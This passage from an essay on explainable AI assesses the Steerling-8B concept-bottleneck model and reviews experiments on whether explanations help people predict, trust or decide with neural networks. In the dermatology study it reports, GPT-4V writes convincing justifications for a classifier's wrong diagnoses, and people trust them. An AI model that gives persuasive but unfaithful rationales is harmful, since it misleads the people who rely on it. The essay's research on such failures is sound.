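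Guide Labs compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size on seven standard tests, two of them in mathematics. The other models' scores come from their developers' reports, so the testing conditions may differ. In the table, rough compute is each model's size multiplied by its number of training tokens, relative to Steerling-8B.

| Model | Training tokens (trillions) | Rough compute | Average score, all tests (%) | Average without mathematics (%) |
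|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1.35 | 1 | 51.6 | 61.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 1.3 | 48.2 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2 | 1.3 | 49.3 | 64.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | 2.3 | 1.7 | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4 | 2.6 | 67.3 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 6 | 3.9 | 60.4 | 70.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 11 | 60.0 | 71.1 |

The company says the other models used 2 to 16 times as much compute as Steerling-8B, and concludes that a model can be both interpretable and competitive. Steerling-8B beats Llama 2 and DeepSeek overall only because of its mathematics score. That score, on a test of school mathematics called GSM8K, rose from 14% to 44% in a final stage of training on text with more mathematics and code. Llama 2, which didn't have that extra training, scored 13%. On the other five tests, Steerling-8B averages about two points less than either model.

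These comparisons can't isolate the concept layer's effect on performance, because the models also differ in their data and design. Guide Labs ran a better experiment by training smaller models on the same data with and without the layer. Loss fell slightly faster with added computation in the models that had it, and the company concluded that the layer worsens performance by a small, fixed amount that doesn't grow with scale. It thinks the faster fall is partly an artefact, because the layer takes up most of the parameters in the smallest models and limits their performance. Guide Labs compared the two versions only up to about 10²⁰ training operations, and Steerling-8B used roughly 700 times as many. A small effect at 8 billion parameters is therefore plausible, but it is extrapolated from much smaller training runs.

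Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which fills in masked words a block at a time instead of writing strictly from left to right. Guide Labs chose this design partly for readability, because training on masked words allows more faithful feature attribution. Its experiment compared each design with and without concepts, so it also leaves out any performance lost by choosing diffusion. Diffusion models can do considerably better than Steerling-8B, as LLaDA does, although LLaDA had more computation.

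### Whether readability improves with scale

Guide Labs claims that its models become more readable as they grow. With more computation, the models got better at detecting the labelled concepts and at keeping the labelled and unlabelled parts separate. The words that each concept promotes also matched its name more closely, and the residual contributed less to the output. In Steerling-8B, the concept layer accounts for about 88% of the contributions to the output.

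This figure covers labelled and unlabelled concepts together. If the labelled concepts contributed 1 to a score, the unlabelled ones 5 and the residual 1, the figure would be 6/7, or 86%, although only 1/7 of the score came from named concepts. The training process also trains the unlabelled concepts to capture what the labelled ones miss, so the residual can shrink without anyone understanding the model better. People might be able to name many of the unlabelled concepts, as they do with the features of sparse autoencoders, but the figure doesn't depend on whether they can.

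All four measures also apply only to the concept layer, which has about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. The company expects this share to fall below 1% in the largest models. The layers beneath it are an ordinary deep network, and none of the measures test whether those layers become easier to read.

### What a readable last step leaves out

In one of the company's examples, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. The concepts that contributed most to part of the reply included "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets". These labels are accurate, but a reply that recommended the single stock could easily involve the same topics. The reply warns of "systemic risk", which is the wrong term, since the danger of owning one stock is that something goes wrong at that company. A list of topics doesn't explain why the model made this mistake.

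Guide Labs acknowledges this limit, writing that it does not claim "the entire model is human-understandable". *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) proposes concept bottlenecks at successive layers of a text model instead of only at the end. The method is meant for understanding text rather than writing it, but layer-by-layer concepts are a natural response to the problem. People would still have to explain how the model gets from one layer's concepts to the next.

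An online post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises a more serious objection: training the concepts to match labels could make the model appear interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions.

The exact sum does not answer this objection, because the residual is defined as h − k − u, which makes the three parts add up to h whatever the concepts are. Replacing the labelled concepts with random ones and recalculating the residual would leave the sum and the output unchanged. The error nodes in attribution graphs guarantee a perfect match in the same way.

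Removing the residual provides better evidence. Guide Labs reports that this had only a small effect on several tests, which suggests that the concept layer provides most of what the model needs for them. But models trained without a residual were less capable, so the company decided to keep it. Neither result distinguishes the contribution of the labelled concepts from that of the unlabelled ones.

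The company also tried to steer the model by adding a concept's direction to its activations. Before the final stage of training, steering brought the chosen concept into the text slightly more than asking for it in the prompt did (1.07 against 0.91 out of 2), but the writing was much worse (0.97 against 1.59). About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the company added them. In the final stage, the company trained the model to respond to added concepts, and both scores improved. The later scores show that people can steer the model this way, but they are weak evidence about what drives its ordinary outputs, because the company had trained it for this kind of test.

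The objection is therefore partly right. Changing a labelled concept while holding the other parts fixed does affect the output scores. But nobody has shown that the concepts' names describe why the earlier layers produced the output.

### The designs compared

| Design | What people can read | Scale so far | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse models | Whole circuits for simple tasks, and some single weights | Tens of millions of nonzero parameters | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |
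| Bridges | Some information inside an existing model | A four-layer model | Training a second, sparse model |
| Concept bottlenecks for specific tasks | The concepts used in the last step | Narrow sets of concepts | Little or none in classification |
| Steerling-8B | The labelled concepts' share of the last step | 8 billion parameters | Apparently small, but not measured at full size |

The designs that reveal the most about a model's computation have the largest drawbacks, and those with small drawbacks reveal only its last step. None performs nearly as well as the strongest models of late 2026. Steerling-8B scores 46% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 44% on GSM8K, while the best models had passed 90% on both by 2025. It also solves only 8.5% of the short programming problems in HumanEval. Most of this gap comes from its small size and budget, not its concept layer, so it doesn't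 show that a readable model of the highest ability is impossible. But premise (4) is that readable networks perform as well as others, and nobody has yet built a readable general-purpose language model that does.

Gao and colleagues hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, released in 2020, and then look for the same patterns in stronger models. They warn that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. They also propose training a bridged sparse model on one narrow but important behaviour in a frontier model, such as deception or refusing requests. This would need far less computation than interpreting the whole model, and the frontier model would keep all its ability.

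## Whether explanations help people understand the network

Premise (5) in the argument for explainable AI is that people understand a network better if they have a post-hoc account of it or if the network is readable. Opacity is relative to a person, so even a perfectly faithful explanation can leave a network opaque to everyone who reads it. To find out whether explanations help, researchers have run experiments with people, which measure four different things:

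- Simulatability: how well people can predict the network's outputs.
- Error detection: how well people notice that an output is wrong.
- Decision quality: how well people do a task with the network's help.
- Felt understanding: how well people think they understand the network, or how much they trust it.

Of the four measures, simulatability comes closest to the claim in premise (5). The other three matter in practice, but people can do well on one measure and badly on another.

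### A readable model whose mistake people missed

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum, not a neural network. One version used the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while another used eight facts about each apartment. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predictions. The apartments and predicted prices were the same for everyone, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

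People who saw the weights of the two-input version were the best at predicting the model's output. In the first experiment, they were also a quarter of a point more confident in its predictions, on a five-point scale, than people who had the eight-input version with hidden weights. This difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices. These participants did not follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments in either experiment, although doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate.

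The measures diverged most clearly for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so its predicted price was much too high. People who saw the model's weights could have worked this out, but their own estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of people who didn't see the weights.

The likely reason is information overload. In the fourth experiment, a note pointing out the unusual apartments almost eliminated the difference. In the third, people estimated every price before they learned about the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. Seeing the weights may therefore distract people from the apartment, but it doesn't seem harmful in itself.

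Even eight weights were too many for most participants. People who saw all eight were worse at predicting the model's output than the other groups, including people who saw none. The participants were lay people doing a short online task, and an engineer with a calculator could have worked out the output easily. Still, the result suggests that people may not be able to use a model even when each of its parts has a clear meaning.

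### Predicting what a network will do

Simulatability, meaning how well a person can predict a network's outputs, is hard to test. If a network classifies film reviews correctly 81% of the time, someone who knows nothing about the network can predict 81% of its outputs by classifying every review correctly. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore chose test cases so that the network was wrong on half of them. They also measured how well people could predict the outputs before seeing any explanations, and counted only the improvement after seeing them.

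The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They worked with two networks, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. In one test, participants studied 16 examples and then predicted a network's outputs for new inputs. In the other, they saw an input with its output and predicted the network's output for an edited version of that input. Before seeing explanations, they predicted about 63% of the outputs correctly for the reviews and 71% for the incomes.

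| Explanation | Gain on reviews (points) | Gain on incomes (points) | Rating for reviews (out of 7) | Rating for incomes (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | 11.3 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| A rule that usually fixes the output | 1.7 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| The most similar stored example | 3.7 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| A series of edits that changes the output | −1.9 | 5.3 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| All four combined | 3.8 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

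Only LIME's gain on incomes was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 20 points. When Hase and Bansal grouped the same answers by type of test instead, stored examples gave a significant gain of 9.5 points on edited inputs. That makes two significant results in 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one on average. But the intervals are wide, so some of the other methods may have helped too.

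People rated each explanation on whether it showed them why the system "thought what it did". The combined explanation was among the highest rated, but it improved predictions of income by only 0.3 points. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people who rated an explanation more highly were better at predicting the network's next output. For the reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 points in the chance of predicting correctly. Asking people whether they understand the network is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they can predict its output.

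Sometimes the explanation itself was misleading. The network judged a review of a "bittersweet" film to be positive, but judged it negative when "bittersweet" was changed to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid". LIME had given each of the replaced words a weight below 0.04, against a starting value of 0.91, so a careful reader would have expected the output to stay the same. After people had seen explanations, only 7 of their 13 answers were right, and no method improved on the answers they gave beforehand.

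Results for images are also mixed. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested feature attributions on 1,150 people in three realistic scenarios and found that the attributions' usefulness varied widely between them. They conclude that people need different kinds of information, not just better attributions. This fits Rudin's complaint, quoted by Hatherley and colleagues, that saliency maps explain nothing "except where the network is looking".

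### Deciding with a network's help

Most of the recent evidence is about how well people make decisions. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies of classification tasks. People who had an AI's predictions and explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, and better than people who had only the predictions by 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If people's accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the predictions and explanations together add about 5 points, and the explanations account for about 1 of them.

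Even that estimate may be too high. The estimated benefit of explanations was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The estimated effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

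Haag left out studies that asked people to predict a model's outputs, so these figures don't directly measure whether people understood the network. Someone could understand it better without making better decisions. If a network is right 95% of the time, a person who always follows it will be right equally often, and even a perfect explanation could add at most 5 percentage points.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review, found that 23 of 34 studies that measured decisions reported better diagnoses. However, many of these studies compared doctors' accuracy before and after they got help, so the improvement may come partly from the AI's predictions rather than its explanations. In one study, correct neurosurgical diagnoses rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with an AI that supplied both predictions and saliency maps, but the result doesn't show how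 much the maps contributed.

In 2024, Julian Senoner and colleagues separated the effect of explanations from the effect of the AI's predictions in the X-ray experiment that Hatherley and colleagues use to defend post-hoc explanations. Radiologists were more accurate with saliency maps than with the AI's predictions alone, and so were factory workers who inspected products for defects. Both groups knew the task well, and the map marked a place that they could check by eye. In the apartment experiments, the note about unusual apartments gave people this kind of help, but the weights did not.

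The maps may have helped radiologists simply by drawing their attention to lesions they had missed. A map can also give a radiologist a reason to doubt the network, by highlighting a patch where nothing is wrong. Only this second kind of help requires the map to be faithful and teaches the radiologist something about the network. The radiologists with maps were better at overruling wrong outputs, which suggests that some of the benefit was of the second kind, but they might also have overruled the network more often because they looked more closely at the X-rays.

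### Trusting outputs that are wrong

Explanations can also make people trust a network when they shouldn't. In *HIVE* (2021), nearly 1,000 people used four kinds of explanation for image classifiers, including saliency maps and prototypes. The explanations increased trust even when the classifier was wrong, and people couldn't use them to tell right outputs from wrong ones. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the experiments asked people to rate vague concepts on a fine-grained scale and didn't show them how strongly each prototype had matched. These are fair criticisms of the prototype results, but later experiments with other designs have also found over-reliance.

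The most informative of these is by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They asked 623 members of the public to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs, with and without an AI that was always right on 10 and wrong on 2. Participants saw either the prediction and its confidence alone or one of three explanations as well. The table shows how much the AI's help changed their accuracy, in percentage points:

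| Explanation | All photographs | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Saliency map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Text by a language model | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The explanations that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, as would be expected if they simply made people more willing to agree with it. Compared with no explanation, the text explanation raised scores by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered them by 6.5 when it was wrong. Because the AI was right five times out of six, the text explanation helped on balance, although the overall differences between the explanations were not statistically significant. If people reacted the same way to a worse AI, the text explanation would do more harm than good once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

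A persuasive explanation can therefore improve people's average decisions without teaching them anything about the network. In this experiment, for example, GPT-4V, a separate model that can process images, justified the classifier's predictions by citing features that dermatologists look for, such as an irregular border. When the classifier mistook a mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V described the mole in terms that fitted melanoma. People trusted the text even when dermatologists had rated it poor.

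Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming skin diseases from photographs. The AI raised the share of correct first answers from 11.5% to 33%, and its wrong outputs had almost no effect on accuracy, whatever the explanation. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protects physicians from being misled. This is plausible, but the physicians' accuracy without the AI was so low that wrong outputs could hardly reduce it. Xu and colleagues also found that medical students deferred to the AI more than physicians did on the same task. But they counted anyone who missed every case the AI got wrong as deferring, and some of those people may simply not have recognised the disease.

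The language model's text had one clear benefit for physicians, which was to raise the correlation between their confidence and their accuracy to 0.49, from 0.08 without AI. Among the public, the text made confidence match accuracy less well when the AI was wrong. Other studies have measured confidence or trust without showing that it was justified. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that explanations increased both among dermatologists, but this is an improvement only if they also became better at telling when the system was wrong.

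Bad explanations can do harm even when the AI's answer is right. *Don't Be Fooled* (2025), an experiment with 160 people, found that wrong explanations alongside correct advice led people to adopt faulty reasoning, and these people did worse at the task after the AI's help ended. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading explanations significantly reduced the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

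Over-reliance isn't inevitable. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which explanations reduced it and another from the same year in which they sometimes increased it. When people see the AI's answer also seems to matter. Xu and colleagues found that people did worse on cases the AI got wrong if they saw its answer before giving their own. They recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, much as people in the third apartment experiment settled on a price first.

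### Whether researchers tested the right people

Defenders of explainable AI can reply that many of these experiments tested the wrong people on the wrong tasks. Lay people can estimate an apartment's price or judge a film review without knowing anything about a model. An explanation can improve their decisions only if it gives them useful information they don't already have.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) calculates how much an explanation could help someone who used it perfectly, and compares this with how much it helps real people. The first figure matters because a study in which even perfect use would add nothing can't show that explanations are useless. The paper reanalyses two earlier experiments, one on detecting deceptive texts and one on judging a text's sentiment. It estimates that effective explanations could improve accuracy by roughly 10% in one and 15% in the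 other over the AI's prediction alone, mainly by helping people use information in the text. In the deception experiment, all three kinds of explanation did improve people's decisions.

The pooled results give this reply only limited support. If explanations helped a lot with suitable tasks and not at all with others, results should vary widely between studies. Haag found that much of the variation came from five of 68 estimates. Without them, the average effect was still only 0.10, and chance could explain most of the remaining variation. Some of the five outliers may come from tasks that suit explanations especially well, but few of the studies that met Haag's criteria found large benefits.

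The objection about the participants is stronger, because internal opacity is a problem for experts with full access to a network, and nobody in the main experiments fit that description. An account of a circuit that would help an engineer find a fault may be no help to a radiologist, who is an expert on X-rays but not on the network that analyzes them.

The evidence about experts comes mostly from researchers testing their own explanations. Gao and colleagues used their account of a bracket-counting circuit to predict mistakes that the full model then made, and another researcher rebuilt a curve detector by hand. These are demanding tests of understanding, and few lay participants have faced comparable ones. But the researchers chose which circuits to explain, and nobody compared them with equally skilled people who had the same access but no explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an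 End* points towards better evidence by applying its method to an audit. It compares five types of explanation by how much they help to identify threats in a model's behaviour.

A convincing experiment would randomly split engineers into two groups, give both the network and the usual tools but only one an explanation, and ask both to predict the network's behaviour on unusual inputs. Both groups should also have the same total time. If an explanation takes a day to read, the engineers without one should have an extra day to experiment.

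### When only another model can use the explanation

Researchers increasingly test explanations on language models instead of people. For example, Tigges and colleagues had a judge model use written descriptions of neurons to predict when those neurons would fire. If the description is a short English sentence, this mostly saves labour, since a person could do the same job more slowly. Researchers can check the substitution by giving people some of the same descriptions and comparing their predictions with the judge's. A judge might predict better than people because it has more knowledge, or because it picks up on wording that people would overlook.

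Short descriptions of neurons can't make a whole large model understandable to a person, because describing all the neurons it needs for a single token would fill a shelf of books. No person could read all the descriptions and answer questions about the model, though an AI could.

An AI that only predicts a neural network's outputs doesn't make the network less opaque to people, because they could get the same outputs by running it. Whether the AI would reduce opacity depends on what else it tells them. Simulatability, the ability to predict a network's outputs, is evidence that people understand the network only when they make the predictions themselves.

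The AI might instead give a short account that people can apply on their own. For example, someone who learns what the two hidden neurons of the exclusive-or network f compute, and how they combine, can work out its output for new inputs. That person understands f better, whether a person or an AI wrote the account. Researchers can test this understanding by asking people to predict outputs for new inputs without the AI's help.

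People would still need a reason to believe an AI's explanation of the network. Even an AI that has read all the descriptions could leave out something important or invent a plausible story, as GPT-4V did when it justified wrong diagnoses. People could test the explanation themselves by switching off a neuron and checking whether the output changes as predicted.
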